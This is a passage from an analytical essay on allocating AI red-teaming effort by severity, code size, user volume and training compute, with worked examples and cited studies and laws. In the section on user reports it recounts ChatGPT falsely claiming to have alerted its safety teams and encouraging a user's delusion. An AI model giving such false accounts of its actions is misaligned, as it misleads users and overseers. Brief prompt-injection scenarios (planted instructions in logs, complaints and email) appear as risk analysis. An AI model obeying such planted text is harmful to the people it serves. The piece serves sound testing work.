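The first premise is right that more severe harms call for more testing, but the increase shouldn't be proportional. The best amount of testing usually grows more slowly than the possible loss, as it did for the refund agent. It also depends on how much of the risk testing can remove. Nuclear weapons are about as severe a harm as there is, yet the *Preparedness Framework* lists them as an area for further research, not among the abilities it tracks most closely. OpenAI explains in its legal framework that making a working weapon takes classified knowledge and hard-to-get material, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified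 setting. More attempts by ordinary testers would do little to change either fact.

Expected loss also understates the case for caution when an organisation or a whole society could not recover from one failure. This supports giving severity extra weight, but it doesn't show that more test attempts are the best use of resources. They clearly aren't when the required failure rate is as low as the strictest in aviation.

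The second premise depends on how much the other terms vary. After one hour of testing, deployment B had an expected loss of $12,000 a year. Suppose attackers plant instructions in the log files of C, the hospital server agent, 100 times a year. C obeys one in 1,000 of them, half of the resulting commands get past the monitors, and each of those costs $20 million. C's expected loss is 100 × 0.001 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $1 million a year. C is far harder to fool than B and attracts a twentieth as many attacks, but its expected loss is more than 80 times as high.

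Severity dominates there because the losses differ by a factor of 400,000. If attackers tried C only once a year, its expected loss would be $10,000, slightly less than B's. Volume of use can vary between deployments as much as severity does, so severity may not always dominate. It is more likely to dominate when one deployment could lose a $50 payment and the other could shut down a hospital than when both could lose thousands of dollars. ISO 26262 in effect rejects the premise for cars, since it lets low exposure and good control cancel out lethal severity.

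The third premise is strongest when a deployment has firm limits. B's owner can read the $50 cap in the payment settings, and C's owner knows that the agent has administrator rights. Neither needs a harm rate. But testers sometimes discover that a limit is weaker than it looks. If the cap applies to each payment and the number of payments is unlimited, an attacker who repeats one trick a thousand times gets $50,000. The owner should therefore treat severity as a first estimate and revise it when testers find a new way to cause harm. Aviation also allows such revisions. Software developers report problems and newly derived requirements to the safety assessors, who can change the level.

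Severity is harder to judge when the harm works through people's beliefs. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says its work on harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to distort an election, is still at an early stage. It expects monitoring after release to deal with many of the manipulation risks better than testing before release.

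### If every model could cause a catastrophe

The main objection is that severity cannot separate one AI deployment from another. A strong general-purpose model might help somebody make a biological weapon, whatever product it is in. Deployment A only helps with homework, but it runs the same model as C. If the worst thing the model could conceivably do decides the class, A, C and D all go in the top class, along with thousands of small products built on similar models. Putting nearly every deployment in one class doesn't help divide a testing budget, and it may do harm if owners respond by giving every deployment the same shallow, expensive-looking tests.

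The objection succeeds against any rule that rates models, but it is weaker against a rule that rates deployments and considers each route to harm separately. Aviation already works this way. The FAA approves software only as part of a specific product, which Holloway and Graydon think may be wise because whether the evidence is adequate depends on the details of a project. The same operating system could be Level A in the flight controls and Level E in the entertainment system. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a set of slides from an avionics company, sums up Level E as "OK to use Windows". Windows can do a great many things, but its level depends on what its failure would do to the aircraft.

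For the four invented deployments, a list of routes might begin like this:

| Deployment | Route to harm | Worst plausible outcome | Who should test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Homework chatbot | A user extracts help with a weapon | Mass casualties | Mainly the model's developer |
| A. Homework chatbot | A student in distress gets encouragement to self-harm | A death | A's owner |
| B. Refund agent | A customer plants an instruction in a complaint | $50, or more if repeated | B's owner |
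| C. Server-maintenance agent | An outsider plants a command in a log file | Hospital systems offline, with deaths possible | C's owner |
| D. Research agents | An agent interferes with the training of a stronger model | No agreed upper limit | The laboratory |

The first row, which caused the trouble, differs from the others because A adds little to a danger that already exists. Anyone who wants weapons advice can ask the same model the same question elsewhere, so it is sensible to direct a large testing effort at the shared model and its safeguards. A's owner still has to check that the safeguards work inside the homework product. If the owner has switched them off or swapped in an openly available model, A creates a new route to weapons advice and belongs at the top after all.

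OpenAI applies a related test. It tracks an ability closely only if the severe harm has a plausible cause, the company can measure the ability, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as a baseline. A fixed date is useful because if developers compared their models with rivals' current ones, each could claim to add no new danger even as the overall danger grew.

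Judging each route separately can leave gaps in testing. Deployers may all assume that the developer tested the route they share, and none may check. The developer cannot foresee every tool that a customer will attach. Routes can also combine. If one agent reads poisoned email and another trusts messages from it, together they may do something that neither owner listed. For D, the route is specific enough, but the outcome is so open-ended that its severity can hardly be rated more precisely than "very high". Within the top severity class, testers need a criterion other than severity to decide where to use the next hour of testing.

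### Frequent smaller harms

A rule based only on the worst case can also miss harms that are modest but common. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause very large harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the law concentrates on catastrophe over more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. OpenAI sets its own threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and leaves lesser harms to its other safety work.

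Suppose one in 1,000 of A's 50 million weekly users asks about student loans, and 1% of the answers contain a mistake that costs the student $1,000. That makes 500 mistakes and $500,000 in losses every week, or $26 million a year. A 2.6% yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster has the same expected cost. A rule based on the worst case does not account for the total loss from these mistakes, because no single one costs more than $1,000.

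Such harms are also cheap to find. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, about 300 independent questions on student loans have a 95% chance of revealing at least one wrong answer. Skipping those questions because the money had gone to weapons experts would be foolish. Adding up the expected loss over all the routes to harm, instead of counting only the worst, avoids this error. A graded scale also helps. In aviation, software that could cause only a minor failure condition must still meet 26 objectives.

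### What aviation has and AI lacks

An AI deployer can follow the order of aviation's steps, but most of the objectives won't transfer because they depend on written requirements. Under DO-178C, developers show that software does what its requirements specify. Holloway and Graydon explain that this establishes safety only because a separate process has ensured that the requirements are safe. They warn that the standard alone would poorly serve developers who usually write their own requirements. A homework chatbot doesn't have requirements in this sense, because its owner can write "explain fractions clearly" and "never encourage self-harm" but can't specify the right reply to every message a child might send.

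Aircraft software also has bounded functions. Cofer describes the aim as showing that the software implements its requirements "and nothing else (no surprises)". Developers therefore trace each piece of source code back to a requirement and remove code that has no purpose. A language model's abilities lie in its weights, which nobody wrote line by line to meet a requirement, and much of its value comes from doing things its developer never listed. Full test coverage of the code that operates the model would also reveal almost nothing about how it answers the next prompt, because one ordinary prompt is enough to run nearly all of that code.

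The older schemes fit machine learning better when the model has a narrow job. In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. A camera system that recognises pedestrians can fail in ways that are hard to predict, but engineers can still state its purpose and rate the harm if it misses somebody. B is closer to that system than to A, because its payment limit holds whatever the model writes. An owner who can't limit what a model might write can often limit what the rest of the deployment does in response, and can then base the severity rating on a limit that somebody can inspect.

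Aviation also separates the rating from the work that depends on it. Holloway and Graydon point out that if assessors rate software too low, its developers are more likely to miss critical errors, and if they rate it too high, the developers waste effort. A company that rates its own AI deployment notices wasted effort immediately but may never feel the effects of missed errors, since much of the harm falls on other people. It therefore has a reason to assume a mild worst case. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should set the rating and write down the route to harm it is based on, so that testers can try to prove it wrong.

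## Codebase size

Unlike severity, code size takes no judgement to measure. A program can count the lines in seconds and get the same number every time. The measure also makes sense for ordinary software. Programmers make mistakes at some rate, so more lines should contain more mistakes, and an auditor needs more time to read them.

### Auditors who charge by the line

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, and their owners usually pay for an outside audit before launch. *Smart Contract Audit Pricing* (2026), a guide from Sherlock, a company that sells these audits, reports that most firms set prices by the number of lines of code, excluding comments. Sherlock allows about 3 days for 500 lines, 18 days for 3,000 and 38 days for 6,000, or roughly 160 lines a day at every size, and its charges rise in proportion. These times are for contests in which many researchers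 search the same code at once, so one person would probably need much longer.

The price of an audit depends on more than the number of lines of code. Sherlock adds 20 to 40% for urgent work, and says that quotes for jobs with similar functions can range from $15,000 to $150,000. QuillAudits, a rival, says that auditors now charge for risk and "logic density", so that 100 lines of standard token code are cheap to check.

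Sherlock's figures on losses are a bigger problem for a rule based on lines of code. Thefts and failures cost blockchain projects about $3.1 billion in the first half of 2025. Bugs in smart contracts caused about $263 million of that, or 8%, while failures of access control caused $1.63 billion. A good audit should catch some access failures too, but the amount of code is a poor guide to how much they could cost. Although Sherlock charges by the line, it advises clients to base their security spending on the money at stake and the project's exposure to attack.

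### Large modules and faulty modules

*Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) examined 140 modules from one release of a large telecommunications system and 246 from another, with more than 5,000 faults between them. The results suggest that size was not the main cause of faults. The fifth of modules with the most faults had 60% of the faults that testers found before release, but only 30% of the code. All the faults found after one of the releases were in a tenth of the modules, which contained just 12% of the code.

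*A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated the work on five releases of Ericsson switching software with about 18,500 faults. The correlation between a module's size and its number of faults ranged from 0.06 to 0.37, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Size therefore accounted for at most 14% of the variation in faults. The study included only modules with reported faults, which may have weakened the correlation. The number of faults in one round of testing was a much better guide to the number in the next, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.96.

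Size predicted faults better in other systems. In an earlier replication, the correlation reached 0.62 for one project. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite work on Eclipse, an open-source programming tool, in which lines of code were the most stable predictor of faults after release. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a 1999 summary from Fenton's group, concludes that lines of code predict the number of faults reasonably well but the number of faults per line very poorly.

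Size is more useful for comparing whole systems than for choosing between modules. Across the ten releases and projects in the three telecommunications studies, the overall number of faults per thousand lines ranged roughly tenfold, from 0.67 to 6.60. Deployment B, the refund agent, has 400 times as much surrounding code as A, the homework chatbot. Even if B's code were as clean as the best of those projects and A's as faulty as the worst, B would have about 1,340 faults and A about 33. When two codebases differ that much in size, the larger one probably has more ordinary faults, but line count doesn't show where they are or how much damage they could do.

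### Size behind other measures

Engineers have proposed dozens of measures that might do better than lines of code. Many count some form of complexity, such as coupling, which is how heavily one part of a program depends on others. In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (1999), El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel argued that many of these measures work only because they rise with size.

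They illustrate the problem with 220 invented classes, a class being a unit of code that groups data with the operations on it. Of the 110 classes with high coupling, 91 are faulty, compared with 19 of the 110 with low coupling. Coupling looks dangerous until the classes are separated by size:

| | Faulty, high coupling | Faulty, low coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Large classes | 90 of 99 | 10 of 11 |
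| Small classes | 1 of 11 | 9 of 99 |
| All classes | 91 of 110 | 19 of 110 |

Regardless of coupling, 91% of large classes were faulty, compared with 9% of small ones. Coupling appeared to matter because most highly coupled classes were large.

El Emam and colleagues then tested real measures on 174 classes from a telecommunications framework, 70 of which contained faults that had caused failures in use. Several measures predicted faults, but none did once the researchers controlled for class size.

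Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that a true confounder has to come before the thing it distorts, whereas engineers can often measure a design's coupling before anyone knows how long the code will be. This objection matters for explaining why faults occur, but a deployer who already has the code only needs to know whether another measure adds information to the line count, and sometimes one does. In a second study, *A Validation of Object-oriented Metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (1999) found that four of 24 measures still predicted faults with size held fixed. The two that were useful for building a prediction model both measured coupling.

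### Predicting vulnerabilities

A security tester cares mainly about vulnerabilities, the faults that let somebody break a security rule, which are much rarer than faults in general. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) studied the Firefox browser and a version of the Linux kernel, each with more than two million lines, and found that fewer than 1.4% of the files had a known vulnerability. The researchers tried 28 measures of complexity (including line count), churn (how often and how much people had changed a file) and developer activity (such as how many people had worked on it).

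In Firefox, vulnerable files tended to be longer, and models built on complexity caught 76 to 86% of them. But the flagged files, at most a third of the total, contained 74 to 85% of all the code. Compared with picking files at random, using these models saved inspectors at most 7% of the reading and at worst added 3%. The other models, which used churn, developer activity, or both together with complexity, caught 68 to 88% of the vulnerable files and saved 16 to 42% of the reading. In Linux, no complexity model met the researchers' target of catching 70% of vulnerable files while wrongly flagging fewer than 25% of the rest. The other models met it in more than half of the trials.

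Even with the better models, more than 95% of the flagged files had no known vulnerability. For one Firefox release, the combined model flagged 2,640 files, which would take a security engineer over seven years to review at one day per file.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) compared using simple measurements of code with using language models to find vulnerabilities in about 220,000 functions from 755 open-source projects. A classifier that used 23 measurements, such as the number of loops, scored 20.3 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms. The best language model tested scored 20.7, and a single measurement achieved more than 90% of that score. GPT-4o scored 5.3, barely better than the 4.4 from random guessing.

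The result for language models is out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly have scored so well on CyberGym, though it is a different task, by counting loops. The result for the measurements holds up better. They contain some information about where vulnerabilities are, but far too little for a tester to rely on.

### Behaviour outside the code

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, so the length of the program around it doesn't indicate how vulnerable the model is to jailbreaks. A's owner could probably switch to a different model by editing one line. The codebase would still have 5,000 lines, but testers would have to retry every jailbreak they had tried on the old model.

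Some of the behaviour also comes from prompts, the written instructions a deployer gives the model. In *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 118 components from 18 open-source AI applications. Each component is a piece of code that connects a prompt to a set of tools. They had good reason to control for size, because an earlier survey of 72 studies had found that ranking modules by length alone predicted faults as well as or better than most of the more sophisticated methods.

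Only ten of the 52 measures tested still predicted maintenance effort, such as the number of bug fixes, once size was held fixed. The best two were the number of distinct places where a component stores its memory and the number of points where it calls the model, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.38. One component of MetaGPT, a system of cooperating agents, calls the model from 12 places in only 439 lines. The number of branches in the code barely predicted effort, with a correlation of 0.06, while measures of branching in the prompt averaged 0.27.

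Xu and colleagues measured maintenance, not security, and their correlations are modest. Still, two components with the same number of lines can need very different amounts of work, partly because of text that a line count excludes.

The software around a model can also have ordinary flaws. Three parts of it matter most for an agent:

- Tool connectors pass the model's requests to other systems. A careless one might paste the model's text straight into a database command, so that an attacker who controls the text also controls the database.
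- Permission checks decide whether a request may go ahead. B's check might compare a refund with the $50 limit before converting the currency.
- Sandboxes confine the programs that an agent runs. One might block access to private files but leave the network open.

A jailbreak campaign could easily miss all three flaws, because it tests the model and the flaws are in the software around it. Finding them requires reading the code or attacking it directly. Prompt injection makes such flaws more dangerous, since it may let an outsider send requests from inside the system.

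### Two million lines against twenty thousand

Suppose C, the hospital server agent, has 20,000 lines of surrounding code. Splitting a testing budget between B and C in proportion to lines would give B 99% of it, even though C's expected loss in the earlier example was $1 million a year and B's was $12,000.

Most of B's code does other jobs for the shop, such as printing shipping labels and displaying products, and the refund agent may have no way to reach it. Perhaps 3,000 lines connect the agent to the payment system and enforce the limit. All 20,000 of C's lines might handle commands that run with administrator rights. Counting only the code that stands between the model's output and a harmful action would give C more than six times as much code review as B. (Deciding which code that is requires knowing the agent's tools and permissions, so the line count is no longer doing the work alone.)

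The narrower count could miss a flaw in the product pages that lets an attacker into the payment system without going through the agent. The shop needs to secure those pages, but it needed to do so before it had an agent, so the cost belongs in its ordinary security budget.

### What the line count is good for

The best argument for code size concerns cost. Once an owner has decided to review a piece of code to a given depth, the number of lines gives a fair estimate of how long the review will take. *Unveiling Hybrid Cyclomatic Complexity* (2025) cites an earlier study in which system size had a higher correlation with testing effort than any other measure. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Test Strategies on Online Optimization* (2024) builds the same idea into a formula:

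effort = lines × effort per line × depth

A module gets a depth of 1 if a model predicts that it is faulty and a smaller fraction, such as 0.1, if not. The smaller fraction saves effort but increases the chance of missing a fault in a module that looked safe. An AI deployer could set the depth by both the harm a component could do and the chance that it is faulty. At Sherlock's rate of 160 lines a day, a full-depth review would take about 19 days for B's 3,000 lines and 125 days for C's 20,000. Reviewing B's entire codebase at that rate would take 34 years.

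AI models can search a large codebase for flaws much faster than people can read it, but twice as much code still takes roughly twice as much computing to read once. If a search cost, for illustration, one cent a line, it would cost $20,000 for B's whole codebase and $200 for C's. C's owner could then afford to repeat the search after every change. B's search would cost more than a year's expected loss from refund fraud, so the other risks to the shop would have to justify a full search.

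People still have to check the flaws a search reports and fix the real ones. The amount of work depends on how many reports there are and how many are false, which line count predicts less well. A single pass won't find everything, and each further pass tends to find fewer new flaws. Attackers can run the same searches on any code they can obtain, which is a good reason to cover obscure parts of a codebase that human reviewers used to skip.

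Code size should therefore set the hours for conventional security review of the connectors, permission checks, sandboxes and other code an agent can reach. The depth of that review should depend on the possible harm, with extra attention to recently changed code. Code size shouldn't affect the budget for attacking the model. A has only 5,000 lines to review, but its testers may still need months to find out what its 50 million weekly users could get it to say.

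## Number of users and volume of use

The number of users looks like a more promising guide to how much testing a deployment needs than the number of lines of code, because a system that more people use has more chances to fail. Regulators in the EU and China already use the number of users to decide which services to examine closely. But "number of users" can refer to several quantities, and a deployment can score high on one and low on another.

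### Four counts

- Registered users are the people who have opened an account. Many accounts lie idle, so regulators often count active users, meaning people who used the service in a given week or month.
- Requests are the messages or tasks that the system handles, which is the volume of use.
- People affected who are not users include anyone the system can harm without their ever touching it.
- Hostile users are those who try to make the system do harm.

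Suppose that each of A's users sends ten messages a week and that C, the hospital server agent, runs 200 commands an hour. The four invented deployments then compare like this:

| | Users | Requests a day | Others affected | Hostile people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Homework chatbot | 50 million a week | 71 million | Classmates and families | Many pranksters, a few with serious aims |
| B. Refund agent | 200,000 | 5,500 | The shop's owners | Customers who attempt 2,000 frauds a year |
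| C. Server-maintenance agent | 30 | 4,800 | Every patient | Outsiders who plant 100 instructions a year |
| D. Research agents | None outside the laboratory | Depends on the research | Possibly everyone | None needed |

B has almost 7,000 times as many users as C, but the two handle about the same number of requests. C's attackers are not users, so even an accurate count of its users would leave them out.

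Chatbots can also harm people who never use them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who wanted to make a girl cry and got step-by-step advice. Another user got help polishing a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams.

### The same failure at a thousand and a billion requests

The best argument for testing popular systems more is that even rare failures happen often when a system is heavily used. If two deployments each fail harmfully once in a million requests, one that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail about once every three years, while one that handles a billion would fail about 1,000 times a day.

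| | 1,000 requests a day | 1 billion requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | One every 2.7 years | 1,000 a day |
| Yearly loss at $1,000 a failure | $365 | $365 million |
| Harm rate that would mean one failure a year | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 in a trillion |
| Clean trials needed to show that rate | 1.1 million | 1.1 trillion |
| Time for users to make 3 million requests | 8.2 years | 4.3 minutes |

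Both deployments have the same harm rate, but the smaller one's owner would be foolish to spend more than a few hundred dollars a year on removing this failure, while the larger one's owner could justify spending millions. Under the assumptions of the refund example, however, a deployment with a million times as many requests justifies only about a thousand times as much testing.

High volume also puts the required harm rate far past Kaur's boundary. The fourth row uses the rule of three, and forecasts from near misses would have to extend very far beyond the test data to fill the gap. But the larger deployment's users make 3 million requests within five minutes of launch, so monitoring can quickly reveal a failure that testers missed. The smaller deployment's owner might wait years for the same evidence.

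When many products share a model, the relevant volume for testing the model's own faults is their combined use. If a fault causes one failure per million requests, ten thousand small products with 1,000 requests a day each would together produce ten failures a day. A typical owner would see one every 2.7 years and probably dismiss it as a fluke. Only the model's developer handles enough requests to justify looking for the fault.

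### From 0.15% to more than a million people

The clearest real example is OpenAI's estimate, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's chief executive said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, which implies about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people, some of whom are also in the first group.

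OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This is lower than the 0.15% share of users, even though it includes implicit signs, presumably because people in distress also write to ChatGPT about other things. At a billion messages a day, 0.05% would be 500,000 messages. A German news report, heise online's *ChatGPT*, mistakenly described the 0.15% as a share of conversations and reported 1.2 million conversations a week instead of 1.2 million people.

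These figures are uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the results substantially, and that its detection system flags some conversations by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, mistakes would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million users.

The figures also measure how often people in danger use ChatGPT, not how often it responds badly, so in the model of expected harm they belong with the share of uses that are hazardous. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and automated graders judged that it behaved as intended in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. But multiplying 1.2 million by the remaining 9% would not give the number of people who received bad responses, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. Clinicians who rated the same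 responses agreed only 71 to 77% of the time, so the standard for a good response is also unsettled.

OpenAI has since published new user numbers but apparently no new share. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users, which would mean about 1.35 million people if the share had stayed the same. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gives no new share but explains that some dangers become visible only across several conversations. A tester who scores one request at a time could miss these dangers, however many requests the system handles.

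The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning also depends on what people use a product to talk about. At ChatGPT's rate, 300 of B's 200,000 customers would show such signs in a week, but the actual number is probably lower because few people confide in a refund agent. A companion app with the same number of users could well have more than 300.

### Laws that count users

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must assess and reduce risks that include illegal content and harm to minors, users' mental well-being,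 elections and public security. It must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The Commission's list of duties does not include adversarial testing, though OpenAI could hardly assess these risks well without some.

The user count that triggered the designation covers only part of ChatGPT. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users of its search function, but Vermeulen and Lemoine note that people can also chat with the model without searching the web. They argue that the chat function may fall within the risk assessment as a "related system", but this has not been settled. Some of the conversations behind the suicidal-planning figures may therefore fall outside the service whose users the Commission counted.

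The law was also slow to take effect. OpenAI had disclosed 120.4 million monthly search users by October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). That was more than two and a half times the threshold, but the new duties begin about 15 months later. Part of the delay came from the legal question of whether a chatbot that writes answers counts as a search engine. Even without that question, a rule that applies only after a service reaches tens of millions of users doesn't protect the people who use it before then.

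China's rules on human-like interactive AI use much lower thresholds. They cover services that imitate a person's character and provide continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. The draft of December 2025, which Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, printed, required a safety assessment at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The government kept both numbers in the final measures, which it issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, lists these triggers in Article 22:

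1. The provider launches a service or adds a human-like interactive function.
2. New technology changes the service significantly.
3. The service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
4. A safety risk could affect national security, the public interest or similar concerns.
5. Regulators specify another circumstance.

Whichever trigger applies, the provider must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial internet regulator. Crossing a user threshold therefore requires another assessment but not a stricter one, and Article 22 sets no further threshold at a higher number, such as ten million users. The assessment must cover safeguards, training data, the handling of users in crisis, protection for minors and older people, complaints, the number and ages of users, and how long they spend on the service. The list does not include attacks on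 the service. A separate article encourages providers to use a government-supported sandbox for security testing but does not require it.

Article 9 comes closer to a sliding scale, because it requires staff and content controls that suit the type and size of the service and the characteristics of its users. But the penalties are small. The law firm Latham & Watkins' guide, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), puts the largest fine under the measures at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000.

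China's lower thresholds make sense because the measures single out a hazardous kind of use before anyone counts users. They exclude customer service and education if these involve no continuing emotional interaction, so A could have 50 million weekly users and need no assessment, while a companion app needs one before it has any users. The launch trigger also means that a company gains nothing by splitting a companion app in two to stay under the threshold, since it would have to assess both apps at launch. The EU threshold has no such backstop, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the designations relied on figures from the companies themselves. (The EU AI Act also uses user numbers, as one criterion among several for general-purpose models.)

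### One hostile user

A user count is a much weaker guide to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one user in a million wants help with a weapon and each of them has a 1% chance of getting it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 5% with 5 million users, 39% with 50 million, and 99% with 500 million. The number of users matters a great deal within this range, but further growth barely changes the chance of at least one success, and the developer should already have tested as if someone will try.

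The calculation also assumes that attackers are a fixed share of users. This may be true of pranksters, who mostly attack products they already use. But someone planning a serious crime might choose an obscure product with weak safeguards over a popular one with strong safeguards, so even a product with 500 users could attract a very dangerous attacker. Attackers can also share what they find, so a jailbreak discovered on a popular service may work on every small product that uses the same model.

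C and D could do great harm without a single hostile user. For C, the number of requests is a better measure of risk than the number of users. At 4,800 commands a day, C runs about 1.75 million commands a year, so a failure that occurs once in a million commands would probably happen within the first year. An estimate of risk still has to combine the number of requests with the harm each failure could do.

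Deployers also have to choose their tests before they know how popular a product will be. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times, calls the original ChatGPT a "slapdash demonstration". ChatGPT's success surprised people, and a testing budget based on OpenAI's expectations at the time would have been far too small.

### Releasing in stages

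A deployer can't predict how many people will want a product but can often limit how many get it. CSET recommends supplementing red teaming with controlled releases, similar to how software companies try a new feature with a small group first. Testers can then see how people actually behave, and the deployer can pay for more testing as the product grows.

The rule of three gives a rough idea of how fast to expand. If the first group makes 10,000 requests without a harmful failure, the harm rate is below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The owner should then expect at most 30 failures if the next stage allows 100,000 requests. If each stage only doubles the number of requests, the limit is six. Six or even 30 bad refunds might be acceptable in order to find a fault, but six successful attacks on hospital servers would not be, so C's owner should address that risk before the first stage.

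This reasoning holds only if later users resemble earlier ones, and often they won't. Early users tend to be enthusiasts, and thieves may ignore a refund agent until it handles enough money to be worth stealing. Small trials also include few people at unusual risk. At ChatGPT's rate, a trial with 2,000 users would include about three people a week who show signs of suicidal planning. If one user in a million is seeking a weapon, a trial with 10,000 users has only a 1% chance of including such a person. Testers therefore have to play the parts of such users themselves, starting in the first stage.

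Staged release also depends on the developer being able to withdraw the model. It can do so if it hosts the model itself, but it can't recall copies of published weights.

### What users can and cannot report

Once a product is public, its users find faults that no tester thought of. Sheahan, who works at OpenAI, describes a way to find these faults without waiting for complaints. AI models search past conversations for users whose mood worsened and judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to have broken OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour in those conversations. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and the code deleted whole rows. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect if the user had not run the code and complained.

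Users' reports of harm are most useful when the harm is obvious, minor and reversible, because somebody has to suffer it first. They are useless if nobody acts on them. In March 2025, OpenAI's executives were receiving emails about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT, according to an extract of the New York Times report on the MIT Media Lab's site. The company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress, according to the Khaleej Times reprint. OpenAI also had not run the right tests for flattery before a ChatGPT update that spring, according to *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, an essay by the former leader of the company's dangerous-capability testing.

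Some users can't report a failure because they don't recognise it. Fortune (2025) recounts that a user named Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a delusion that ChatGPT encouraged, and came out of it with the help of another chatbot. Brooks had believed in a mathematical discovery that turned out to be worthless. When Brooks then asked to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely claimed to have alerted OpenAI's safety teams, according to the news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Brooks contacted the company directly and received several automated messages before reaching a person.

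Other users do not want to report. Someone who gets a chatbot to help with a scam is pleased with the result, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot wrote the message. Sheahan's method found the gift-card request only because the user sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". The most serious harms may leave nobody to complain. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to a therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died.

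If a chatbot with many users makes spreadsheet errors, users will quickly find and report them, so paid testers add little by looking for the same faults. Testers should spend more of their time on failures that users would welcome, overlook or die from, because millions of additional users may encounter more of these failures without anyone reporting them.

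## Training compute and model capability

Developers and regulators often base the amount of testing on the model inside a product rather than on the product's users, code and worst cases, which differ from one product to the next. They measure either the compute used to train the model or what the trained model can do. Training compute is much easier to check, but capability is closer to what people worry about.

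### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a typical language model, a good estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

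An outsider can check a developer's reported training compute against its hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Records of chip purchases, cloud rental and electricity would make it hard for the developer to claim only a tenth of that. The developer also knows the figure before training begins, so a rule based on compute can apply before a dangerous model exists.

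To measure capability, testers have to design tasks, give the finished model good tools and prompts, and judge the results. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task or that the testers didn't try hard enough. OpenAI therefore treats any single measurement of a frontier model as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do.

In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether regulators should use training compute as a convenient but inaccurate measure of risk. Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it was the best available first filter, because it correlates with capability and risk and outsiders can verify it early. Hooker replied, in effect, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast to rely on, since small new models had already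 outperformed much larger old ones.

The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Heim and Koessler supported using legal compute thresholds, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act, to identify models for closer examination, but warned against using compute alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Neither paper supports doubling the testing whenever compute doubles.

### Abilities that the count leaves out

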